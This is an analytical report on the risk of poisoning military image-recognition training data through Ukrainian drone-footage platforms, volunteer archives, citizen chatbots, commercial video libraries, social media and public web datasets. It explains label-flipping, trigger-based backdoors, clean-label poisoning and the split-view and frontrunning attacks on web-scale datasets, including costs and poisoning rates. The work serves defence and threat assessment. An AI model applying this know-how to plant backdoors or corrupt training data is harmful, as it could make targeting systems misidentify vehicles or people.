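# Poisoning military training data through crowdsourced, open-source and commercial imagery

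## How recognition models learn from images, and what poisoning is

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. For armed forces, the main concern is image recognition. Militaries train models to recognise vehicles, aircraft and people in drone video and satellite pictures, and some of the training images come from volunteers, social media, public datasets and companies that sell satellite imagery. Anyone who can influence those images, or the descriptions attached to them, might in principle influence the model's output.

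*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and attacks on image models in the decade after that. Most research on poisoning image models concerns classifiers, which give one answer for a whole picture. Searching a landscape requires an object detector, which finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and names its class. In *AutoDetect*, a study of military vehicle detection from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) doubt that attacks on classifiers transfer directly to detectors.

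### From photograph to detector

To build a detector, developers first gather images of the objects that interest them, ideally from the angles and through the sensors that the finished system will use. They then remove duplicates, blurred frames and irrelevant scenes, and convert the remaining images to a common size and format. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that this process can make tampering harder to detect, because normalising and deduplicating data may remove the superficial irregularities that would have revealed it.

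Labelling comes next. A label tells a model what an image, or a marked part of it, shows. For an object detector, an annotator draws a box around each object and attaches a class name such as "tank". Even a simple detector can take a lot of labelling. The baseline road-sign detector in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had only three classes to tell apart, but it was trained on 8,612 images, each with its own boxes and labels.

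During training, the model produces an output for each image, and a loss function turns the gap between that output and the label into a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal values, its parameters, to bring the total down. Gu and colleagues write the goal for a classifier as follows:

Θ* = the Θ that minimises Σ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, zᵢ its label, F_Θ the model with parameters Θ, and L the loss. The loss is calculated as if every label were correct. If somebody has labelled a tank as a truck, the loss falls when the model calls that tank a truck, and only the correctly labelled tanks in the set counteract this.

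A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. In the road-sign detector that Gu and colleagues used, one network extracted visual features, a second proposed regions that might hold an object, and a third decided what each region contained, if anything. Liezenga and colleagues list the failures an attacker might seek: a wrong class, a box in the wrong place, too many detections, or no detection at all. A missing detection is arguably the worst for a military user, because nothing appears on the screen for an operator to question.

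Few developers train a model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of images for a particular task. A model already trained on a large stock of ordinary photographs responds to many kinds of edges and shapes, so developers can keep much of it and retrain the rest. According to Liezenga and colleagues, military developers are adopting this practice from civilian ones because working without pretrained models or open datasets is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. A military model can therefore be exposed to poisoning through images that nobody in the armed forces chose.

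Finally, developers hold some labelled images back from training and test the model on them. The score measures only how well the model's answers match the labels on images like those in the collection. A fault that appears only on images absent from the test set does not affect the score. If the held-back images have the same wrong labels as the training images, repeating the error raises the score.

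### What an attacker changes

Each training example pairs an image with a label, so an attacker can alter the image, the label or both. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by which of these is altered, while Vassilev and colleagues sort them mainly by the attacker's goal. A defender needs both methods, because the goal determines the damage and the altered part determines where to look.

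Some attackers want to make a model so unreliable that its owner cannot use it. The NIST taxonomy classifies this as availability poisoning. A simple method is to spread wrong labels across the dataset, although Vassilev and colleagues caution that this may require poisoning a large percentage of the samples. The attack is also comparatively easy to notice, because the model scores lower on ordinary measures of accuracy.

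A mislabelled sample is a training image whose label is wrong, by mistake or by design. An attacker who concentrates wrong labels on one kind of object can make the model misidentify that object while still recognising most others correctly. In the NIST taxonomy this is targeted poisoning, or subpopulation poisoning where it covers a whole group of similar samples. Vassilev and colleagues observe that this is simple for an adversary who controls the labels, because a few samples with the wanted label can be enough to teach the model the error. Hershkovitz gives a hypothetical military example in which enemy vehicles are labelled "civilian trucks" in the training set and a drone-imagery model then under-reports threats.

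To create a backdoor, an attacker gets the model to learn a link between a trigger, which is a visual pattern or feature, and a wrong output of the attacker's choosing. The model performs normally when the trigger is absent. Deep networks can learn such a link because, as Zhao and colleagues note, they can memorise outlying or poisoned samples without doing noticeably worse on the rest. According to the NIST glossary, the trigger must also be rare in normal operation, since frequent errors would make users suspicious. In another of Hershkovitz's hypotheticals, a painted symbol causes a model to report any ship bearing it as friendly. The symbol would be rare enough only if ordinary ships did not carry anything similar.

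In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the image, but its label still looks correct to a person. The technique can serve any of the goals above, and attackers use it because they often can't control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools assign its label. Similarly, when an army downloads pictures and has its own analysts annotate them, an attacker may be able to supply the pictures but not the labels. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors with false labels.

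Two measures recur in poisoning experiments. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. A backdoor succeeds only if the attack success rate is high and the model's accuracy on clean images stays normal.

### Evasion, decoys, error and drift

A recognition model can fail in the field for several reasons other than poisoning. The table compares them, and its examples are illustrations, not reported incidents.

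| | Where the fault lies | Hostile intent | Military illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training images or labels | Yes | Someone adds pictures of rocket launchers, labelled as lorries, to a public dataset that an army later uses |
| Evasion | The input to a finished model | Yes | A crew fixes a printed pattern, computed against the enemy's detector, to the roof of a tank, and the detector misses it |
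| Decoy | The object in front of the camera | Yes | An inflatable tank stands in a field, and the detector reports a tank |
| Honest labelling error | Training labels | No | An annotator working from a blurred frame marks a self-propelled gun as a tank |
| Drift | The gap between old training images and the present world | Usually not | Crews weld anti-drone cages over their turrets, and a detector trained on older pictures overlooks the vehicles |

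Evasion means fooling a finished model with altered inputs, without touching its training data. The parameters Θ stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a change to one input x that alters the model's answer. A decoy, which is simpler still, is a physical imitation of a military object. A detector that labels an inflatable tank as a tank is working as trained, and a human analyst given the same image might well agree with it.

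Honest error is harder to distinguish from poisoning, because the two can produce identical data. A tank labelled "truck" has the same effect on training whether the annotator mislabelled it by mistake or on purpose. The NIST taxonomy excludes inaccuracy that no adversary caused, which makes sense for a catalogue of attacks but gives an investigator little help. A batch of wrong labels is evidence of a fault, but an investigator needs further evidence to identify an attack, such as the identity of whoever supplied the batch or a pattern in the errors that would benefit somebody.

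The usual remedy for drift, the world changing after training, is to retrain on recent images, and each round of retraining gives outsiders another opportunity to poison the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators retrain these systems on fresh sensor data to keep up with changes in the plant, and an attacker can use that moment to pass off corrupted signals as normal. The three real poisoning cases in the taxonomy, none of which involved a military image model, also affected systems that continued to learn from outside submissions after release: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal.

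### The stop sign as a test case

Two studies from 2017, both about stop signs with something stuck to them, show how easily evasion and poisoning run together.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained two road-sign classifiers on public datasets with no poisoned images. Using full knowledge of the finished models, they computed patterns of black and white stickers designed to work across many distances and angles. With one such pattern on a real stop sign, a classifier identified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every test image from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. The researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand, so the result applies to classifiers, not detectors. Vassilev and colleagues list this attack as evasion.

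Gu and colleagues created a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector by training it on images in which a yellow square went with a false label. When they put an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign. The note worked because of this training. A detector trained on clean images still classified 82% of signs with such a square correctly.

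Hershkovitz merges the two studies. The memorandum cites Eykholt and colleagues for the "Post-it on a stop sign", its example of how trivial triggers can "activate latent poisoning". The Post-it comes from the other study, and the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues used were neither trivial nor connected to anything latent in the training data. However, the same passage refers to "poisoned or brittle perception models", and "brittle" does describe the classifiers that the stickers fooled. The field's terminology also makes the mistake easy to make, because Liezenga and colleagues call the trigger in their poisoning experiments an adversarial patch, a term that also covers patterns computed for evasion.

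The distinction matters for defence because an investigator who mistook the sticker result for poisoning would search the training images and find nothing. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if defences against evasion improved, since neural networks are designed to recognise particular properties of an image and treat them specially. A rough test is to show the suspicious marking to a comparable model trained on data from trusted sources. If that model also fails, evasion is the more likely explanation. If it is not fooled, a backdoor becomes more likely but is not proven, because evasion patterns computed against one model only sometimes fool another.

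### The argument in five premises

The claim that an adversary could plant a backdoor in a military recognition model through its imagery depends on five premises, and all of them have to hold:

1. Outsiders can influence images or labels on which militaries train.
2. The altered material survives selection and labelling.
3. Enough of it survives to change the model.
4. The attacker can show the trigger to the sensor in the field.
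5. Checks before and after training miss the alteration.

The premises are not independent. A person who posts a photograph controls its pixels but perhaps not its label, so the first premise may hold for an army that annotates everything itself, but its annotators can still remove false labels at the second. Any poisoned images that get past them are then clean-label ones. The third and fifth premises are in tension. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large fraction of it, so an attacker who raises the poisoning rate to be sure of an effect also raises the risk of discovery.

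The fourth premise sets backdoors apart, because in the NIST taxonomy they are the only attacks that require control over both the training data and the data that the finished model receives. That combination would be hard to arrange in much of civilian life, but war makes part of it easier because the adversary owns many of the objects the sensor observes. Liezenga and colleagues consider it improbable that an attacker could inject digital noise into a well-defended military system, but think that a printed patch on a tank or a building might suffice. It is unclear whether such a patch would stay visible from a drone or a satellite.

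A plain mislabelling attack can work without the fourth premise, because the model errs whenever an object of that kind appears, even if the vehicle is unmarked. Clean-label attacks without a trigger also exist, but those in the NIST taxonomy mostly affect specific images the attacker chose in advance, and an attacker can rarely predict the exact frame a drone will record.

Dropping the trigger makes the fifth premise harder to satisfy. Liezenga and colleagues point out that extensive testing will reveal a class that the model always gets wrong, unless the test labels contain the same error. The attacker also loses control over when the model fails and which side benefits. If both armies use the same type of vehicle, the model will misidentify it on both sides. Only an attacker who wants only delay could also do without the fifth premise, because retraining a model that fails its tests takes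 its owner time.

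## Drone footage from soldiers, volunteers and citizens

Ukraine is a good place to test the first premise, that outsiders can influence the images militaries use to train models, because its government has described in some detail how it turns drone video into training data. Soldiers film the fighting and upload the video to military systems, volunteers run some of the systems that collect it, and citizens report what they see through a government chatbot. These groups have very different access, and the soldiers' video is the only material that public evidence shows ending up in a training set.

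### From the drone crew to the training set

Most of the documented footage passes through DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system, where troops share a digital map of the front, watch live drone video and record the results of their missions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that DELTA carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. Avengers, software that runs inside DELTA, automatically detects enemy equipment in the streams.

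The team behind DELTA also built Avengers Labs, a platform on which companies train models for drones. According to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine), the platform holds five million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding new ones. Yurii Myronenko, then a deputy defence minister, told Macaulay (2026), for *Inside Ukraine's plans to become a global military data hub*, that the ministry handpicks the best samples so the set covers varied conditions and keeps up with changes at the front.

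Five million frames is a small selection, equivalent to about 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. DELTA would carry 1,250 hours in a single day even if each stream lasted only a minute. One altered video slipped into DELTA would therefore have little chance of being used for training. Footage that shows something unusual would have better odds, because people looking for new equipment and conditions will tend to pick it.

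A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026. Brave1, a government-backed organisation that funds defence companies and connects them with military units, built it on software from the US company Palantir. The first datasets contain visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* states that service members collected this material, which means that soldiers' footage becomes training data. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 companies had access by June 2026. A fault in a shared dataset could recur in many of these companies' products.

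Models trained on Avengers data already steer weapons. In one common use, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own course during the final approach. In another, the drone enters an assigned area and finds a target by itself. The ministry says its detection system finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. Operators therefore have reason to expect misses, and a few more caused by poisoning might not surprise them.

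Foreign forces may come to depend on the same frames. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Britain signed an agreement on access in August 2026, and that in September its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine had announced a similar partnership with Germany in April.

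Russia's defence ministry claims to have a comparable service. In a statement carried by the state outlet Sputnik in October 2026 (*Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI*), the ministry said that more than 40 organisations had joined and that developers could use processed video from the combat flights of first-person-view drones and other multirotor and fixed-wing aircraft. Earlier that year, analysts interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* had judged Russia to be behind Ukraine in bringing such data together. The ministry's statement gives no details of who selects or labels the Russian footage.

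### Military units and their strike videos

Under a scheme called ePoints, Ukrainian units earn points for uploading video of successful strikes, and can spend them on drones and other equipment in Brave1's online market. The BBC reported in *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that a destroyed tank earned 40 points, a damaged one 20, and a multiple rocket launcher up to 50.

The top 50 of about 400 participating units account for around 70% of all recorded strikes, according to *Speed & Scale* (2026), a study by graduate students at Columbia SIPA. Figures in Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement* show that one special operations centre of Ukraine's security service earned 101,074 of the 914,101 points awarded in a single month, or 11%. Both shares are based on strikes rather than frames chosen for training, so they may not carry over to the datasets.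 If they do, an insider at one of the leading units could influence far more images than an insider at an average one.

Crews record each result on video in DELTA, and the Innovation Development Fund of Ukraine's digital ministry verifies it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026). The BBC met some of the analysts who do this work in a Kyiv office block. They watch the footage, decide whether the crew hit or destroyed the target, and award the points. One said artillery was the hardest target to judge because Russian crews hide it so well. The team was then examining thousands of hits a day, and by June 2026 the average had passed 6,600.

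The checks have failed at least once. In *Destruction rating*, the Ukrainian journalist Yurii Butusov investigated a brigade that reported more destroyed targets in December 2024 than the country's best drone units. Neighbouring units, which knew the area, doubted the total. Butusov found that the database listed one Russian soldier's death several times. It also listed two assault groups of four as killed, although the video did not show this, and an armoured vehicle as destroyed, although nothing had hit it. He did not allege fraud, but attributed the errors to looser verification inside the brigade and a change of control in Kyiv that left it unclear who was in charge of the verification team. The brigade lost 300 points, and neighbouring units were to be able to cross-check each other's strike reports from then on.

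A soldier quoted by the BBC complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points.

False strike records matter for training only if somebody uses them as labels, and no public source shows that anyone does. The effect would also depend on the model. An undamaged vehicle marked "destroyed" is a mislabelled sample for a model that assesses damage, but the same frame might be a good sample for a detector that only identifies vehicle types. Macaulay reports that Avengers already scans video to confirm damage, so a model that assesses damage is in use. If its developers trained it on strike records that it had helped to confirm, it could reinforce its own mistakes.

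The analysts check only part of what a defender against poisoning would want checked. They have to identify the target because the tariff depends on its type, and that should catch a lorry claimed as a tank. But they have no obvious reason to look for small alterations elsewhere in the picture, and footage of a real strike on a real tank would pass with or without such alterations. In Butusov's case, the first warning came from people who knew what had happened on that stretch of front, which a team that sees only the frames would not know.

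Russian Telegram channels and bot accounts circulated a video of a supposed journalistic investigation, which falsely claimed that Ukrainian soldiers upload old or AI-generated strike videos to DELTA and obtain them from a site called StrikeVidMarket. Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, found no such site and noted in *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* that the video named no author or newsroom. Ukrinform has an interest in the matter, but anyone can check these points. Soldiers faking footage to mislead their own side is still a realistic worry. The Institute for the Study of War, in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), thinks that some Russian units may be using AI-altered footage to persuade their own leadership that they have met deadlines.

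All of these contributors are soldiers, whereas the first premise concerns outsiders. To use this route, an adversary would have to recruit a soldier, take over an account or break into DELTA. The ministry reports that an independent assessment found DELTA still complied with cybersecurity standards after Avengers was added. This finding offers some reassurance about break-ins but has no bearing on what a legitimate user uploads.

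The enemy can still influence the footage without any access, by changing what the camera records. Russian troops decide how their vehicles look and where their decoys stand. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds "eyes" of Ukraine's partners with phantom advances* reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has complained that Russia manipulates the picture in DELTA to create an impression of advances. Similarly, an inflatable tank that deceived both the drone crew and the annotator could enter a training set under the label "tank". This influence is weak because the enemy controls neither the label nor the ministry's choice of frames.

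### Volunteers between the crew and the archive

OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, shows how much footage a volunteer intermediary can hold. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said it had collected two million hours of video since 2022 (Hunder, 2024, *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*). The feeds came from more than 15,000 drone crews, and the archive was growing by five or six terabytes a day. The team built OCHI so that commanders could watch video from all nearby crews side by side on one screen. They later realised that the video might be useful as a record of the war and began to store it.

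The public cannot upload to such a system, since the crews are soldiers. The risk lies with the people and computers that handle the footage after it leaves the crews. An intruder who gained control of the archive could alter footage from thousands of crews, whereas a dishonest crew can alter only its own. OCHI also began as a live display, which has little need to record where each file came from and who has handled it, and those records are hard to reconstruct later.

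It is less clear whether OCHI's video has trained any model. Dmitriev spoke of what the footage could teach one, such as how to spot targets or which angles of attack work best, but Hunder's report does not name a model that had learned from it. A later report, *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026), probably does not settle the question. It says the government's March 2026 portal gives allies direct access to more than two million hours of drone footage, or 228 years. Both numbers match those Dmitriev gave in December 2024. At five terabytes a day, the archive would have grown a good deal by 2026, so the figures may come from the older story. The ministry's rules also forbid direct access. OCHI could be among the minor sources of Avengers Labs, but no public document confirms it.

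The roles of volunteers and the state overlap. dev.ua describes Dmitriev as both the founder of OCHI and an adviser to the defence ministry. Hunder reports that in 2024 the ministry's Avengers collected video from CCTV as well as soldiers' drones. If any of those cameras belonged to towns or businesses, people outside the armed forces could have influenced what Avengers received, though not necessarily what the ministry later chose for training.

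Developers who work outside the central platforms told Euromaidan Press that footage varies widely in quality and is often scattered across units and databases. One called cleaning and labelling the most expensive part of the work. A company that gathers its own dataset from friendly units or volunteers does not benefit from the ministry's selection. Its dataset will probably also be smaller, in which case the same number of altered images makes up a larger share of it.

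### Citizens and the eVorog chatbot

Citizens had the most open channel of the three groups. After the invasion of February 2022, Ukraine's interior ministry created a Telegram chatbot through which people could report Russian troops. Slava Banik, who directed the development of electronic services at the digital ministry, told Business Insider that reports through this early version took a long time to verify and that Russian bots often flooded it with disinformation (*Ukrainian Citizens Are Using a Bot to Help Spot Russian Troops*, 2022). The article does not cover how many false reports arrived or whether any of them misled a unit.

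The digital ministry launched a replacement, eVorog ("e-Enemy"), in March 2022. Users first log in through Diia, the state app that holds Ukrainians' identity documents. Diia then sends the user to a Telegram chatbot, which asks whether they are the primary source, what kind of troops were there, how many, how they were moving and when. More than 260,000 people used eVorog in roughly the first month.

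Banik was confident that every report now came from a real person. Three years later Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said more cautiously that the login reduces the risk of fake information from Russian sources. Rubryka's *'YeVoroh' chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians report hundreds of hostile activities weekly* reports his remarks and puts the total by March 2025 at more than 660,000 messages. Fedorov's claim is safer, because a login makes false reports harder to produce in bulk but cannot establish that any given report is true.

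Business Insider interviewed two users who had submitted reports of events they had not witnessed themselves. Sofiya Danylova, an editor in Kyiv, used the early chatbot to upload videos of Russian vehicles that friends had filmed in a village near the advancing troops. Slava Churpita, who owned a bar in Kyiv, passed on a neighbour's sighting of possible drones and marked it as second-hand. Both acted in good faith, but checking Danylova's identity would not have revealed who filmed the videos.

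Fake copies of the chatbot are a separate problem. *The enemy is cloning government chatbots*, a warning from Chuguiv Hromada, a local authority in the Kharkiv region, reports six of them. Some clones steal money or pass data to Russia, so the main danger is that Russia receives genuine reports, not that Ukraine receives false ones.

No public source shows that citizen reports reach a training set. Business Insider, Rubryka and the digital ministry all treat them as intelligence about the enemy's movements. In a statement carried by UNN, the ministry compared their value to the armed forces with that of satellite images. The early chatbot is therefore a case of flooding a reporting channel, not of poisoning a model. Poisoning would have required someone to save pictures from the false reports, select them, label them and add them to a dataset. A team training models for drones would also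 have limited use for such pictures, because phone pictures taken in a village street show vehicles from a very different angle than drone footage does.

The episode is still relevant to anyone who plans to collect training images from the public. When a channel was open to anonymous users, Russia sent false material in bulk, and people had to spend time checking each false report.

### What the access rules cover

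Ukraine's published rules strictly limit who may use the data on its training platforms. A company that applies to Avengers Labs must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, no business there, no sanctions against it and no presence in occupied territory. The law firm Asters, in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026), explains that the legal basis, a cabinet resolution of March 2026, forbids any direct access that would let a company extract, copy or transfer the ministry's material. Developers who want to use Brave1 Dataroom must pass a security procedure. Livingstone reports that British firms work inside a closed environment from which they cannot download the dataset. The ministry also anonymises the data and releases it after a delay.

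These measures protect secrets. Macaulay asked how Ukraine would stop the platform from revealing troop movements or new technology, and Myronenko described outside audits and a layer of software between the dataset and the customer. Russia's defence ministry likewise says that cryptography and authentication regulate access to its service.

The risk of poisoning depends on who supplied each frame and what anyone checked before adding it to the dataset. Neither the ministry's criteria for Avengers Labs nor the summary by Asters mentions a test for incoming footage. This is only weak evidence that no such test exists, because a country at war has good reason to keep its checks secret. The handpicking that Myronenko described is itself a check, since somebody looks at the samples, but a person choosing clear and varied pictures is not necessarily looking for tampering.

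The restrictions on users can indirectly make poisoning both harder to plan and harder to detect. An attacker who cannot copy the dataset will find it harder to learn what it contains and where it has few examples. But a company that cannot download the frames may be unable to inspect them itself. Anonymising could also remove details, such as crew and place, that an investigator would use to trace a bad batch to its origin. The company can test its finished model on its own images, but it has to trust the ministry for the integrity of the training data.

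### A commercial library with undisclosed sources

Buyers of commercial footage may know even less. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that also labels imagery for a US intelligence agency, offers more than half a million hours of drone video from the war in Ukraine. DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* reports that the company has already labelled and validated the video for aerial object detection, vehicle classification and ground activity. Approved users in Ukraine and NATO countries can immediately train models on it.

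The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not tell DefenseScoop where the video came from. Customers may learn more under contract, but if they do not, they cannot tell whether a clip came from a military unit, a volunteer archive or a public Telegram channel. They also cannot compare clips from different suppliers, which is one way to notice that a single source has an odd pattern of labels.

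Validation by the seller is useful, but how much it protects against poisoning depends on what the seller examined. Checking that each box surrounds a vehicle and has the right class name would expose crude mislabelling, but not who filmed the video or whether anyone altered it before the company acquired it. Kant expects the collection to appeal most to developers who want to save time on labelling and validation, the stages at which their own staff would otherwise look closely at the images.

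## Social media images, public datasets and pretrained models

A company can build a recognition model for drones without a ministry's archive. It can collect pictures from social media, download a labelled dataset from a public website and start from a model that someone else has trained. Anyone can publish such material, so outsiders can influence it, but how much of it reaches military models is less clear.

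### Open material in Ukrainian drones

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. Bondar found that Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets rather than developing large, general models. Small models run on cheap chips that fit aboard a drone, and developers can retrain them quickly when conditions at the front change. The firms get their training images from their own battlefield operations, selected parts of the defence ministry's dataset or social media.

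The firms also build on open-source vision software and existing models to save time and money. Bondar told Breaking Defense (*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, 2025) that most of the algorithms guiding Ukrainian drones on their final approach derive from free, publicly available models. Developers then retrain these models on classified footage.

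At least one company, ZIR, has trained its software on open-source data, according to a CSIS study. The software is part of a module that lets a strike drone find and lock on to targets from a kilometre away. ZIR trained it to identify infantry, tanks, artillery and air-defence systems, as well as civilian cars and minivans. The study does not specify where the data came from or who labelled it. Because the classes include civilian vehicles, confusing one class with another could be dangerous.

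Ten altered images make up 1% of a 1,000-image set but would be only 0.0002% of the five million frames on the ministry's own platform.

Volunteers and private companies also helped label the ministry's dataset, because the ministry lacked the staff to do it. The Avengers team, which began as a group of volunteers, then introduced labelling standards for matters such as resolution, season and metadata. These standards make honest annotators consistent, but a dishonest one could follow them and still label a rocket launcher as a lorry. The team's separate validation set is a better safeguard. It shares no content with the training data and shows, for example, one type of tank in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone netting. Like any test set, it is more likely to expose consistent mislabelling than a backdoor.

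Volunteers also search Telegram for photos and videos of Russian vehicles, according to Breaking Defense. The article describes this as a source of intelligence and does not make clear how much of it became training data. Bondar notes that footage from a high-flying reconnaissance drone may not suit a model for a low-flying attack drone, because the angle and distance differ. Drone video that units and bloggers post online would be more useful to a developer than street photographs, and so a better means of poisoning a model.

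### From a feed to a training set

Two academic projects describe how researchers turn social media posts into labelled images. A defence company building a targeting model would have to follow much the same steps, though neither project produced such a model.

In *A Call to Arms*, Abedin, Bais and colleagues (2025) set out to track weapons in the Ukraine war, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They collected all 5,601 posts that the Twitter account @UAWeapons published from its launch in February 2022 to the end of that year, along with 7,060 images. They chose the account because it compiled pictures from several others, which saved them work but put an extra step between them and whoever had taken each picture. Anyone whose photograph the account picked up could have contributed to the dataset without knowing it existed.

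The researchers selected 567 of these images that showed varied scenes and weapons. They drew boxes by hand around grenades, land mines, rocket-propelled grenades, anti-tank weapons and insignia. The text of a post seldom described the specific object pictured, so the researchers had to choose the labels themselves. A hostile poster could therefore have influenced the pixels but not the labels, which leaves only clean-label poisoning. Some classes were very small, with 44 boxes for land mines and 43 for anti-tank weapons.

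That was too little for fine-tuning, so Abedin and colleagues added 26,315 images of tanks, aircraft, soldiers and other subjects from a dataset on Kaggle, a website where users share data. About 96% of the final 27,386 images therefore came from a source whose compiler could choose both the pictures and the labels. The researchers do not describe any check of the Kaggle labels, so their careful work by hand protected only a small part of the training set.

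They then fine-tuned YOLOv11, a publicly available detector, and tested it on 3,054 images. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed objects and false alarms, was 0.892 for tanks and 0.094 for insignia. It was zero for civilians, but the test set contained only one civilian. With so few examples, testers cannot tell a poisoned class from one that the model never learned.

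In *Machine Learning Object Detection for Open-Source Intelligence*, Sabetta, a cadet at the US Military Academy at West Point, used models to do most of the labelling. Sabetta wanted to know how much military equipment an adversary could find in TikTok videos, many of which soldiers post themselves. A social media analytics firm supplied 306 hours of video, from which Sabetta extracted 1,099,951 frames, about one per second. A pretrained Microsoft model named the objects in each frame, and a Facebook language model sorted those names into aircraft, ground vehicles, maritime equipment, weapons and non-military objects.

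The language model classed every label containing the word "trousers" as a weapon. Sabetta noticed the error and had GPT-4 classify the labels again. The two models' classifications differed for 56,858 frames. A list of permitted words resolved most of the differences, and Sabetta classified the remaining 738 distinct frames by hand. A final check of 100 frames from each category found that 21 of the 500 (4.2%) were misclassified. The error rate across the whole collection may differ, because 79% of all frames were non-military but only 20% of the checked frames were.

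Automatic labelling may give outsiders some influence over labels as well as pictures. A picture designed to fool the labelling model might receive the wrong label, so an evasion attack on that model could also poison the training data. Spot checks of 500 images offer limited protection. If one image in 1,000 had been altered, a random sample of that size would contain no altered images about 61% of the time.

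Cody Buntain, one of Abedin's co-authors, recommends looking beyond the image to who posted it, how old the account is, what it shared before and how the post spread. Buntain also warns, in the University of Maryland College of Information's *When the Feed Becomes the Front Line*, that public corrections have become less reliable because people anywhere may deny a real event for ideological reasons or for money. A developer who takes images from a compilation account, or buys them in bulk, may no longer have the information these checks require.

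Buntain sees a further problem in places where few people post, because most of the available content there comes from the most powerful or best-organised groups. The same could be true of images of a new weapon. The first pictures of a new Russian vehicle may well come from Russian sources, and a developer in a hurry might have little else to train on.

### Datasets that change after curation

The largest public image datasets are usually lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because distributing the images would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user has to download the images from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider can therefore replace images after the dataset has been compiled.

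Carlini and colleagues' first attack, split-view poisoning, works because web domains expire. When an owner stops paying, someone else can buy the domain and put a different picture at the listed address. The caption in the list stays the same, so the attacker controls only the image. They examined ten datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned pictures, and calculated that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or roughly 40,000 pictures.

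New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the older lists, the researchers bought some expired domains and counted requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

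They also looked for signs that somebody had carried out such an attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), for which they still had the original pictures, one domain fitted the pattern, but a speculator had bought it and was serving advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

The second attack, frontrunning, targets pages that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a regular schedule, and many developers train models on them. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, though they expected bans and editing limits to reduce the figure in practice. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

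Frontrunning matters less for a vehicle detector because developers use copies of Wikipedia mainly to train language models, though some image datasets list many pictures from Wikipedia articles. Later work on text has found other openings, such as public comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that 3.4% of 181,857 web pages sampled from a large crawl had them. When developers used a model to rewrite the collected text before training, only some types of poison survived, so material can enter a collection without reaching the model.

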